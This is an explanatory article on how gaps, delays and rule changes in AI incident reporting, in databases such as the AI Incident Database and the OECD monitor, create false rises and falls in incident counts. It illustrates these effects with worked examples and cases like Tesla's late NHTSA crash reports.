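# Gaps in AI incident reporting and the false trend breaks they create

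## How an AI incident becomes a number in a trend

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm or, in some databases, nearly did. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian and a fraudster cloning a daughter's voice to extort money from her father. Several organisations keep public records of such events, and journalists, researchers and governments use the yearly totals to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The totals have risen steeply. Most readers see them in the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

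An AI incident is counted only after someone notices it, someone reports it, and an editor or agency accepts the report. A reporting regime is the set of rules, people and systems that determine who reports which incidents, how fast and to whom. When a regime pauses, changes its rules or gains new reporters, the count can change even if AI systems are causing as much harm as before.

### From event to entry

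On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car reportedly struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that opened in 2020, recorded the case as Incident 1361. Atherton (2026), the archive's lead editor, listed it on 2 February as the last of 108 additions in the *AI Incident Roundup* for November to January.

Some incidents take years to be recorded. In June 2021, police in Maryland arrested and detained the wrong woman, allegedly because of a facial recognition lead. The case became Incident 1476 almost five years later, and the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (Atherton, 2026) lists it among 148 new entries.

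In both cases, somebody could see the harm. But Incident 1575 concerns Eightfold AI hiring software that allegedly scored job applicants in secret, and an applicant who does not know about a score has nothing to report. Even when someone notices a harm, it must appear in a public document, such as a press article, court filing or regulator's notice, before the AI Incident Database (AIID) can include it. The database therefore represents what its *Initial Collection Methodology* calls "public incidents", not everything that has gone wrong.

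Anyone may submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its *About* page urges people to do so when in doubt. Editors then decide whether to include it. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), they check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, actual or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. For the causal link, they use a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A chatbot's wrong answer normally doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it. Nor does a service outage, even if many thousands of users complain, unless it had a more serious consequence.

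The editors put material that points to a danger without an actual event into a separate class called issues. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described a backlog of issues in the review queue two years after the database opened.

Each accepted event gets one incident ID, and later articles about it go under the same ID. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 3,000 reports for about 750 incidents, so a chart of reports would be about four times as high as a chart of incidents.

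Incidents also vary widely in how much harm they represent. When Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, the database gained one incident. It also gained one when a fraudster with a cloned voice targeted one man in Washington for $13,000. Paeth and colleagues describe the same problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database's editors count the scandal as one incident. One entry per family would be just as logical, and those entries could outnumber all others that year.

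### Event date and report date

The event date is the day an incident happened. The report date is the day somebody filed a report of it with the regime, and the time between the two is the reporting delay. A case in the AI Incident Database also has the day the first article came out, the day an editor created the ID, and the day a total that includes the case became public. According to the database's *Apps and Summaries* page, its chart of reporting lag measures the time between the incident and the publication of the first report, so it leaves out any delay between publication and entry into the database.

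When AI incidents are counted by event date, some are dated by a later record, such as a lawsuit or public report, instead of by the harm itself. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the day of the harmful event or, failing that, the day harm first occurred in an ongoing episode or the earliest identifiable event in a series. If none of these is available, editors use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of harm, and finally the publication date of the main source. In the Dutch case, Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to the families ended.

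Analysts can count incidents by event date or by report date. The Maryland arrest adds one to 2021 by event date, but one to 2026 by report date. An event-date series shows when harm happened, but its most recent stretch is always incomplete because some cases haven't been reported yet. A report-date series doesn't change once a period closes, but it mixes recent events with old ones.

### How the main records collect

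The AI Incident Database relies on very few human editors. Its *About* page names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors are the next-largest source, with 156. A research assistant compiled the entries from before the launch by using links that two AI researchers had assembled to choose search terms, then reading whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of Google results. The early years of the series thus came largely from one retrospective search, and the later years from continuing submissions under what the database describes as a "growing rule set".

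The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automates the counting of AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, Event Registry, a commercial service, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor takes the groups related to AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then classify the individual articles too, and the monitor uses the majority label. It then compares each new case with the ten most similar existing ones to avoid counting an event twice.

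That safeguard is limited because the monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to show up as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after a death could produce a second incident, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to the first. The OECD's page also gives two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

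A third record, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to label every incident in the AIID by type of risk, cause and severity, based on the AIID's reports. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The labels show, for example, that fraud and targeted manipulation took a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. But labels cannot fill gaps in the AIID's collection, and MIT warns of sampling bias and calls the trends indicative. A rise in the tracker also does not independently confirm a rise in the AIID, because both cover the same incidents. These limits matter because the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have both drawn on the tracker's trends, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

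Since 2021, an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency changed the order's reporting thresholds in 2025. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's roads to report collisions. Legal reporting duties, which newer laws extend to some developers of AI models, make the record less dependent on press coverage. But crash records cover only vehicles, and companies need not report crashes below the threshold.

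A single event, such as the Santa Monica collision, can qualify for several of these records at once, so adding their totals together would count some events more than once. The totals also differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the OECD monitor reaching 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID's 362 for all of 2025. Stanford HAI observes that both records show a sharp increase. This agreement is some evidence of a real rise, because a change in the AIID's editing could not affect the OECD's count. But both records draw on news coverage, so both counts would also rise if the press became more interested in AI.

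### The Stanford series and its revisions

Stanford HAI takes its yearly totals from the AIID, and those totals are widely reused. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the series for a general audience. In *Time*, Booth (2026) used the database's counts to support the observation that AI's potential to cause harm "has become clearer".

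The totals for past years keep changing as editors add old cases. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023. Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gave 233 for 2024 and described this as a rise of 56.4 percent. That implies a total of about 149 for 2023, about a fifth more than the figure first published. Footnotes in the 2025 and 2026 editions warn readers about such revisions, but people quote the growth rates without the footnotes.

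| Edition of the AI Index | Newest year | Year before, in the same edition | Growth within the edition | Growth between first-published totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 (2023) | about 93 | 32% | – |
| 2025 | 233 (2024) | about 149 | 56% | 89% |
| 2026 | 362 (2025) | 233 | 55% | 55% |

The last two columns give different growth rates for 2024. The 56 percent compares a new total with one that editors had an extra year to add incidents to, so it probably understates the growth. The 89 percent compares two totals of about the same age, which is fairer, but if the editors worked faster, it counts that as growth in incidents. A reader of the published rates would conclude that incidents grew at a steady pace in 2024 and 2025, but growth slowed markedly when measured from first-published totals.

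The 2026 edition also gives the same figure for 2024 as the previous edition, 233, although the AIID had kept adding incidents from that year. Seven of the 108 incidents in Atherton's winter roundup are dated 2024. Removals might have cancelled out the additions, but Stanford HAI more probably carried the old figure forward.

The 2025 count of 362 is also out of date. The 2026 edition came out in April, and at least 37 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July have event dates in 2025, which raises that year's total by about a tenth.

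### Three factors behind every count

A simple identity separates the things that can move a count:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure (*E*) is the amount of use an AI system gets, measured in miles, users, conversations or another unit of use in which harm could occur. If *H* is the number of real incidents and *N* is the number recorded, the reporting probability is *N*/*H*, the share of real incidents that are recorded. The identity *N* = *E* × (*H*/*E*) × (*N*/*H*), where *H*/*E* is the number of real incidents per unit of exposure, holds by definition because *E* and *H* cancel.

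Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 20 in every million end in harm. That makes 200 incidents. If one in ten reaches a database, the count is 20. If the count rises to 40 the next year, the reason could be that the number of conversations doubled, the rate of harm doubled, or the share of incidents reaching the database doubled.

| | Conversations | Harms per million | Real incidents | Share recorded | Count |
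|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2, if reporting improved | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Year 2, if use grew | 20 million | 20 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Year 2, if the chatbot became more harmful | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |

If reporting improved, no more people were harmed than the year before. If use grew, twice as many people were harmed, although each conversation was as safe as before. The product itself got worse only in the last case. The count is 40 in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires outside information on use or reporting. Because the factors multiply, modest changes can also combine to double the count, as when use and reporting probability each rise by 41 percent.

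Reuel attributes the 2024 increase to the expanding use of AI, which raises exposure, and to heightened public awareness, which may also have raised the probability that people report incidents. She does not estimate how much each contributed, and could not do so from the AIID's figures alone. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

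In practice, the third factor includes how incidents are counted as well as the chance that somebody files a report. An AIID editor may combine thousands of harms into one entry, the OECD's software may split one event into two, and a regulator may raise the threshold for a reportable crash. Each changes the number of records per real incident while the harm stays the same.

A false trend break is a jump or drop in a series caused by a change in reporting rather than in the harm itself. The improved-reporting case in the table is an example. In the growth-in-use case, the rise is real because more people were harmed, but it would be wrong to conclude that the technology had become more dangerous to use.

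False breaks differ in how long they last. A pulse is a short spike or dip. While following fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 Kosovo cases entered the AIID in a single three-month batch. Their event dates run from August 2025 to May 2026. On a chart drawn by report date, AI incidents in Kosovo would seem to rise sharply in the middle of 2026 and then fall. Atherton warns against reading the data this way.

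A level shift is a lasting move to a higher or lower count. In November 2024 the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for sorting its news. If the language models accept more stories than the older techniques did, the count for every month after the switch will be higher than it would otherwise have been. To keep the series consistent, the OECD began reclassifying its older entries with the new method.

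## What a reporting pause does to the count

When reporting stops and later resumes, a chart of AI incidents usually shows a dip followed by a spike. Both are temporary, and their size depends on the backlog of reports that are due or received but not yet filed, processed or published.

### The delay formula

The reports that reach an agency in one month concern incidents from several months. Suppose 100 AI incidents happen every month and companies report all of them, 50 percent in the same month, 30 percent one month later and 20 percent two months later. In October the agency receives 50 reports about October, 30 about September and 20 about August, which makes 100. The general formula is

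*R*(*t*) = Σ *H*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) × *d*(*t* − *s*), summed over every month *s* up to and including *t*

Here *R*(*t*) is the number of reports that arrive in month *t*, *H*(*s*) is the number of real incidents in month *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability that one of those incidents is reported. *d*(*t* − *s*) is the share of reports that arrive *t* − *s* months after the incident. These shares add up to 1 because every report has some delay, even if it is zero.

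Epidemiologists use the same formula to relate infections to reported cases. Ma, Van Mieghem and Kitsak (2023) derive it from probabilities in *Reporting delays*. A report arrives on day 10 if the event happened on day 10 and the delay was zero, or if the event happened on day 9 and the delay was one day, and so on. Adding the probabilities of these combinations gives the chance of a report on day 10. The derivation assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when the event happened. A pause breaks that assumption because incidents during the pause take longer to be reported than others, so the delay shares have to vary by event month.

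*Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) attaches the reporting probability to the date of the report instead of the date of the event, and puts it in front of the sum. *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (2020) does the same. This suits a testing programme that finds a larger or smaller share of cases over time, but it describes a pause badly. Setting the probability to zero for three months deletes the reports due in those months, and the formula doesn't restore them when reporting resumes. If the reports eventually arrive, the pause has lengthened the delays without changing the probability that an event is reported.

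A low reporting probability does not distort a trend if that probability stays constant. Goldwasser and colleagues cite an estimate that official counts captured only 13 percent of COVID-19 infections through September 2020. But they don't need to know the share to calculate how fast an epidemic is spreading, because a constant share cancels out. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, similarly note that reported data breaches in the United States rise and fall in proportion to actual breaches if the ratio between them is constant.

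### A three-month pause

Suppose again that 100 incidents happen every month, but companies now report each one in the month it happens. The agency accepts no reports in months 4 to 6. It reopens in month 7, takes in new reports as usual, and clears the 300 waiting reports, half in month 7 and half in month 8.

| Month of incident | Filed in month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 8 | Month 9 | Total by event date |
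|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 100 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | – | 100 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | – | 100 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 0 | 50 | 50 | – | 100 |
| 7 | – | – | – | – | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| 8 | – | – | – | – | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 9 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| **Total by report date** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 100 | |

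The monthly counts by report date are 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 250, 250, and 100 for the first nine months, and the counts for the four quarters are 300, 0, 600, and 300. The counts by event date are 100 for every month and 300 for every quarter. A reader who saw only the report-date chart might conclude that AI incidents stopped in the spring and returned at twice their old level in the summer.

Disease surveillance papers use a similar table, with columns for the length of the delay instead of the month of filing. In *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017), each row adds up to the true total for its period. Reports that arrive on the same date lie along a diagonal, as *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2020) explains.

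Wu, Hosking and Ravishanker (1993), in *Reallocation Outliers in Time Series*, call this pattern a reallocation, meaning a block of unusually low and high values that add up to what the undisturbed series would have given. Months 4 to 8 in the example add up to 500, as they would have without the pause. Wu and colleagues say the pattern is common in business and economic data. It also occurs in incident reporting. Avanzi and colleagues found that notices of small data breaches in Indiana were 24 percent below the modelled level in the last quarter of 2017 and 31 percent above it in the next.

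Dividing the count by exposure does not remove the distortion. If people use the AI systems 10 million times a month, the reported rate per million uses goes from 10 to 0, then to 25, then back to 10. A change in the denominator can also distort the rate. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes dips in US case counts around Thanksgiving and New Year, when health departments closed. The share of doctor visits that involved COVID-like illness rose on the same holidays because people put off routine appointments, which reduced total visits.

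The shape of the spike also depends on how fast the agency processes reports. An agency that can process 250 reports a month clears the backlog in two months, because 100 new reports arrive each month, leaving room for 150 old ones. At 125 reports a month it would need a year. At 110 it would need 30 months, and the chart would show counts 10 percent above the true level for that whole period, which most readers would take for a lasting rise in incidents.

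### When the event-date series is flat

The event-date series becomes flat only after the agency has filed the whole backlog. At the end of month 6, it shows zero for months 4 to 6, as the report-date series does. At the end of month 7, half of the backlog is still missing, and the counts depend on the order in which the agency files reports. If it starts with the oldest, months 4 to 6 show 100, 50 and 0, as if incidents had been dying out. If it starts with the newest, they show 0, 50 and 100, as if incidents had stopped and then recovered. An even selection gives 50 for each month. All three patterns are provisional, and none shows a real change in the number of incidents.

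The series also depends on correct dates. In the data behind *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022), some events have no date of occurrence, and in most years a suspiciously large number fall on January 1, probably because whoever entered them knew only the year. Suppose companies in the example gave 90 of the 300 late reports the filing date instead of the incident date. The event-date series would then permanently show 70 incidents a month in months 4 to 6 and 145 a month in months 7 and 8.

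Because of ordinary reporting delays, a pause also affects reports of incidents from before it began. With the 50, 30 and 20 percent shares from the start of this section, 300 overdue reports would still have accumulated by the end of month 6, and the report-date series would look the same as before. But 70 of the overdue reports would concern incidents from when the agency was still open, 20 from month 2 and 50 from month 3.

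How far back a reporting pause affects the count depends on the kind of incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days between incident and report for autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the mean was 17 days and the median was one day. A three-month gap in collection would therefore affect deepfake incidents mostly from those three months, but it would also affect vehicle incidents from long before.

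In Abraham and colleagues' vehicle data, the trend depends on whether incidents are counted by event date or report date. One of their regressions shows incidents by event date rising about 44 percent every three years between 2014 and early 2025, while the trend by report date was downward. A linear fit to the same event-date counts showed no clear trend, so the evidence for a rise is weak. Still, an analyst who used only report dates would have found a decline that the event dates do not support.

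### Lost reports

Some backlogs never fully clear because companies lose records, employees who knew about an incident leave, or an agency may decide not to ask for old reports. Suppose 40 percent of the backlog in the example is never reported. The agency then receives 180 old reports instead of 300, or 90 in each of months 7 and 8. The count for each of those months is 190 instead of 250, and the third-quarter total is 480 instead of 600.

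The year now totals 1,080. If 100 incidents a month continue to happen and reporting works normally, the next year totals 1,200. If the year before the pause also had 1,200, a chart of annual totals shows a 10 percent fall followed by an 11 percent rise, even though the number of incidents that happened each year did not change. A government that had introduced a safety rule in the year of the pause might take credit for the fall, and its critics might blame the rise on a later decision.

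Counting by event date does not recover the lost reports. If the losses fall evenly, the count for each month from 4 to 6 will stay at 60, because the reporting probability for incidents in those months has dropped from 1 to 0.6. The event-date series still places the shortfall in the right months, whereas in the report-date series it appears only as a smaller spike. A reader who doesn't know how many reports were waiting cannot tell that 190 should have been 250.

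If a pause lasts *g* months and a share *L* of the backlog disappears, the year loses *gL* months' worth of reports, and the next year appears to grow by *gL* / (12 − *gL*). In the example, this false growth is 1.2 / 10.8, or 11 percent. If the entire backlog disappeared, it would be 3 / 9, or 33 percent. Even losing all the reports from a single month produces false growth of 9 percent.

### The echo a year later

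A pause can distort comparisons long after the agency has cleared the backlog. In the version of the example with no losses, suppose that the second year is entirely normal. Analysts often compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, to allow for seasonal patterns. By report date, they would find this:

| Quarter | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 300 | 0% |
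| Second | 0 | 300 | cannot be calculated |
| Third | 600 | 300 | −50% |
| Fourth | 300 | 300 | 0% |

Nothing unusual has happened for almost a year, and incidents appear to have halved in the third quarter only because the quarter used for comparison contains six months of reports.

Economists call a similar problem a base effect. The European Central Bank (2021) uses the term for the change in annual inflation when an unusually large monthly price change from 12 months earlier drops out of the calculation. For example, the collapse in oil prices in early 2020 pushed up annual energy inflation in spring 2021. That comparison was easy to misread, but it was between two true prices, because oil really had become cheaper in 2020. In the incident example, the earlier figure resulted from the pause.

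The pause also distorts rolling 12-month totals a year later. If there were also 100 incidents a month before the example begins, the rolling total falls from 1,200 to 900 by the end of month 6 and returns to 1,200 by the end of month 8. It stays level until month 15, climbs to 1,500 by month 18 and is back at 1,200 by month 20. At the peak, the 12-month window includes the backlog but not the empty months. A smooth curve can look more convincing than a jagged monthly chart, but here it shows incidents rising by 25% a year after the pause ended.

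When reports are lost, a pause distorts later year-on-year comparisons differently depending on whether incidents are counted by report date or event date. If 40 percent of the backlog is lost, the count by report date falls 37.5 percent in the third quarter of the second year, from 480 to 300. The count by event date is unchanged in that quarter, but it rises 67 percent in the second quarter, from 180 to 300. Two analysts with the same records could therefore announce a sharp fall and a sharp rise within a few months of each other.

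A pause leaves annual totals unchanged only if the agency clears the backlog within the same year. Suppose the agency instead stops accepting reports from November to January and clears the whole backlog in February and March. The first year totals 1,000 and the second 1,400, which looks like a 40 percent rise even though no report was lost and the number of incidents never changed. The third year's total of 1,200 then looks like a 14 percent improvement.

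### Delayed, lost and worsened

When reporting pauses, some reports may arrive late, others may never arrive, and extra harm may occur because nobody received the warning that would have led to a fix. Only the extra harm increases the actual number of incidents.

Disease surveillance shows how a reporting gap could cause extra harm. Many systems raise an alarm when the weekly case count passes a threshold. As *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence* explains, late reports can keep the count under the threshold until most of them arrive. Health officials then notice an outbreak late, or miss it.

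Suppose that a fault in an AI product appears just as the pause begins. Incidents rise to 120, 140 and 160 in months 4, 5 and 6. When the agency reopens, the company learns of the fault from the reports and fixes it at once, and incidents return to 100 from month 7. The backlog is now 420 reports, and the count by report date is 310 in each of months 7 and 8. Of those 620 reports, 200 concern new incidents, 300 concern incidents that would have happened during the pause anyway, and 120 concern extra incidents caused by the fault. The count by report date peaks in the two months after the fix, which could make the fix look like the cause.

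An analyst can't tell from the size of the spike how much extra harm there was. If 120 of the 420 reports went missing, months 7 and 8 would each show 250 and the year would total 1,200, the same as in the pause with no fault and no losses. The event dates would help only a little. If the losses fell evenly, months 4 to 6 would show 86, 100 and 114. An analyst might notice the upward slope, but the three months together would still contain the normal 300. The number of reports that were waiting, or a second source that kept running, would help tell the cases apart.

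An accident in England shows how much estimates of the extra harm can differ. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, files with 15,861 positive COVID-19 tests failed to load into the national contact-tracing system. The patients still received their results, but contact tracers reached them and the people they had met later than usual. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared the affected patients with 43,742 others who had tested positive at about the same time. Tracing typically finished six days after the test for the affected patients and three days after for the others.

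The late warnings were most likely to harm people who met an infected contact of the original patient. Among those who met such a contact outside the home, 7.9 percent became infected in the delayed group and 5.9 percent in the comparison group. But most reported contacts were within households, where the delay made no clear difference, and the overall infection rates were almost the same in both groups. Findlater and colleagues found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

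The number of delayed records is known almost exactly, but the harm caused by the delay is still disputed. An earlier modelling study attributed more than 125,000 infections and 1,500 deaths to it. Findlater and colleagues argue that the study's reliance on regional trends could have exaggerated the effect, since infections were already rising faster in some regions than in others. Their own method could understate the effect, because it covers only contacts whom patients named, deaths were too rare to reveal a small difference, and tracing was also slow in the comparison group.

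### The shapes that lapses leave

If a reporting law takes effect six months late and doesn't cover earlier incidents, incidents in the example appear to double, from 600 in the first year to 1,200 in the second. If the law does require companies to report the earlier incidents, the series begins with a spike instead.

Suppose a new rule raises the reporting threshold and exempts 30 percent of incidents from month 7 onwards. If companies report immediately, the monthly count drops from 100 to 70 in month 7 and stays there. If they instead report 50 percent of incidents in the same month, 30 percent the next month and 20 percent the month after, and the rule applies only to incidents that occur from month 7 onwards, the report-date series falls to 85 in month 7, 76 in month 8 and 70 in month 9, because reports about older incidents are still arriving under the old rule. The event-date series,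 once complete, drops straight to 70 in month 7.

A new reporter has the opposite effect. If an organisation starts reporting 50 incidents a month that nobody had reported before, the monthly count rises from 100 to 150. Avanzi and colleagues describe this problem in commercial and public databases of data breaches, which can grow because new laws require more firms to report or because the databases add sources. A new reporter may also bring an archive of old cases. Those cases create a spike in counts by report date, but in counts by event date they raise the earlier months and make the jump smaller.

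The table uses the figures from the examples. For the late start, it assumes the law should have applied from month 1 but took effect in month 7.

| Lapse | Shape by report date | Shape by event date |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with the backlog cleared in full | Dip to 0, then a spike to 250 that makes up for it | Temporary dip, then flat at 100 once all reports are in |
| Late start | Nothing for six months, then a step up to 100; a spike first if companies must report old incidents | Nothing before month 7; if companies must report old incidents, the earlier months fill in as far as records allow |
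| New threshold that exempts 30% of incidents | Lasting fall to 70, gradual if reports are slow | Lasting fall to 70, sharp at the date from which the rule covers incidents |
| New reporter that adds 50 incidents a month | Lasting rise to 150, with a spike if the reporter files old cases | Lasting rise to 150, with a smaller step if old cases raise the earlier months |
| Lost data, 40% of a three-month backlog | Dip to 0, then a spike to 190 that is too small to make up for it | Permanent dip to 60 in months 4 to 6 |

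## Reports that arrive late and periods that are never measured

### Tesla's late crash reports

On 19 August 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed late. Before its 2025 amendment, the agency's crash reporting order required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days. According to the notice that opened the inquiry, NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, many in a single batch and others on a rolling basis.

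The inquiry, AQ25002, is an audit query, NHTSA's standard procedure for checking whether a company has met its legal duties. It covers an estimated 2.6 million vehicles. The notice lists 123 reports, and their reference numbers are clustered. For example, 13 fall between 7383 and 7399. If NHTSA numbers reports as they arrive, Tesla filed the late ones in several bursts.

Tesla told NHTSA that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the fault. In a letter of 25 September, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to explain each delay and to list every outage since August 2021 that had affected its database software or the flow of data from its cars. NHTSA also had preliminary information that communication faults in the cars might have contributed.

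The letter also asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash. The deadline of one or five days runs from that notice, not from the crash. Suppose a car crashes on 1 March, a fault hides the data until 1 September, and the company files a report on 2 September. The report comes six months after the crash, but the company may have met the deadline if it learned of the crash only on 1 September. A regulator could enforce such a deadline perfectly and still have a record that is months behind.

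NHTSA had received allegations that Tesla knew of reportable crashes from customers' claims but had not reported them, so its September letter demanded a list of those crashes. In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for reportable crashes, which would show whether more late reports were still to come.

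Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November, along with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). The request asks NHTSA to keep marked parts of the response secret permanently, on the grounds that they would show competitors how Tesla finds and investigates incidents. If those parts include the dates of the outages, outside analysts cannot tell which months of Tesla's record were incomplete. The inquiry appears to have led to no published finding or penalty in 2026. Claims Journal reported that fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

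Late reports distort a chart that counts incidents by report date, even if every report is accurate. Suppose a carmaker's vehicles have 10 reportable crashes a month, and a fault hides 6 of them each month for 10 months. The company then repairs the fault and finds the 60 old crashes. It can file them all at once or spread them over six months.

| Monthly crash count | Months 1 to 10 | Month 11 | Months 12 to 16 | Month 17 |
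|---|---|---|---|---|
| By report date, old crashes filed in one batch | 4 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| By report date, old crashes filed over six months | 4 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| By event date, once all reports are in | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The batch produces seven times the normal count, which would make most readers suspect an error. The rolling reports are easier to misread because crashes seem to double and stay doubled for half a year.

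The low counts before the repair can also mislead. When an agency stops accepting reports, the count drops to zero and people notice. Here reports keep arriving, and a count of 4 instead of 10 looks like a 60 percent improvement in safety. If the carmaker had released new driving software at about the time the fault began, people might credit the software for the drop. In the delay formula, the fault lengthens the delay for only some crashes.

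### England's missing Covid cases

The number of crashes stays the same throughout the Tesla example, but the loading failure that delayed contact tracing in England in autumn 2020 hid a real rise in COVID-19 cases. Public Health England, which then compiled the country's case count, used spreadsheet files to load results from commercial laboratories into its system. The BBC reported that the agency had used an old Excel format with room for about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so a file could hold only about 1,400 cases, and any further cases were lost.

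The agency reported 15,841 missing cases, 20 fewer than Findlater and colleagues later gave, and added them to the national totals for 3 and 4 October. The table compares the published UK counts with the agency's daily breakdown of the missing English cases.

| Date in 2020 | Published count | Missing cases | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 7,143 | 1,415 | 8,558 |
| 30 September | 7,108 | 3,049 | 10,157 |
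| 1 October | 6,914 | 4,133 | 11,047 |
| 2 October | 6,968 | 4,786 | 11,754 |
| 3 October | 12,872 | – | about 10,000 a day, on average over 3 and 4 October |
| 4 October | 22,961 | – | as above |
| 5 October | 12,594 | 0 | 12,594 |

From 29 September to 2 October, the published count was flat at about 7,000, while the corrected count rose by 37 percent. Much of the difference came from a limit on file size. Once a file was full, any further cases were lost, so the published count stopped rising while the epidemic grew.

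The published count on 4 October was more than three times that of two days earlier, and the next day it fell by 45 percent. The backlog caused most of both changes, but cases really had risen, and after the correction they were far above 7,000 a day. The government's dashboard also showed cases by the date of the test. Once the agency had loaded the missing results, that series assigned them to the days when people took the tests, so it showed the rise on the correct dates.

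### Reports that nobody had analysed

England's missing cases entered the count late because the agency had failed to load them. At the US National Vulnerability Database, reports arrived on time but then waited for analysis. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database, which covers security flaws in software. Other organisations give each newly disclosed flaw an identifier and a short description. NIST's analysts then add a severity score, the type of weakness and a list of affected products.

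In February 2024, NIST cut this work back sharply. The security firm VulnCheck counted 12,720 flaws added to the database between 12 February and mid-May, of which 11,885, or 93 percent, had not been analysed. NIST hired a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed that target. In March 2025, it said it was again analysing flaws about as fast as before the slowdown, but submissions had risen by 32 percent in 2024, so the backlog was still growing. The next month, NIST marked flaws published before 2018 as deferred, meaning it no longer planned to prioritise them. The number of recorded flaws then rose sharply in 2026.

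The slowdown hardly affected the total number of flaws in the database, because each one gets an entry before anyone analyses it, but it did affect every count that depends on the analysis. A chart of severe flaws by NIST's score would have shown them almost disappearing in the spring of 2024, and a search for flaws in a particular product would have missed most of the new ones.

A count of analysed reports can also reflect staffing rather than submissions. Suppose an agency receives and analyses 100 reports a month. Submissions then rise to 132 a month, but the agency still analyses 100, so a chart of analysed reports stays flat while the backlog grows by 32 a month. If the agency then hires more analysts, the chart rises even if submissions have stopped growing.

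AI incident records have similar queues. McGregor and colleagues described a backlog of issues in the AI Incident Database's early years, and MIT's tracker depends on labels added after an incident enters the database. If the labelling fell behind, a chart of AI fraud would turn downward while the total number of incidents kept rising. The unlabelled incidents would already be in the database, so the chart would recover once the labels were complete.

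### A month without prices

The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 left a gap in inflation data that nobody could fill with late reports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the Consumer Price Index (CPI), a leading measure of US inflation, from prices and rents that it collects every month. Its funding lapsed on 1 October, and it collected no prices for the index until after the shutdown ended on 12 November.

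BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains why staff did not collect October's prices later. The surveys are not designed to rely on people's memory of past prices, and the rent survey uses a different sample of homes every month. BLS also lacked the resources to collect two months of data in the two weeks left in November. A few parts of the index use sources other than surveys, and BLS later obtained most of the October data from those sources.

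For the rest, BLS used imputation, filling each gap with an estimate. It normally starts by looking for similar items with a price in the same month. There were none in October, so BLS used its last resort and copied the last price collected.
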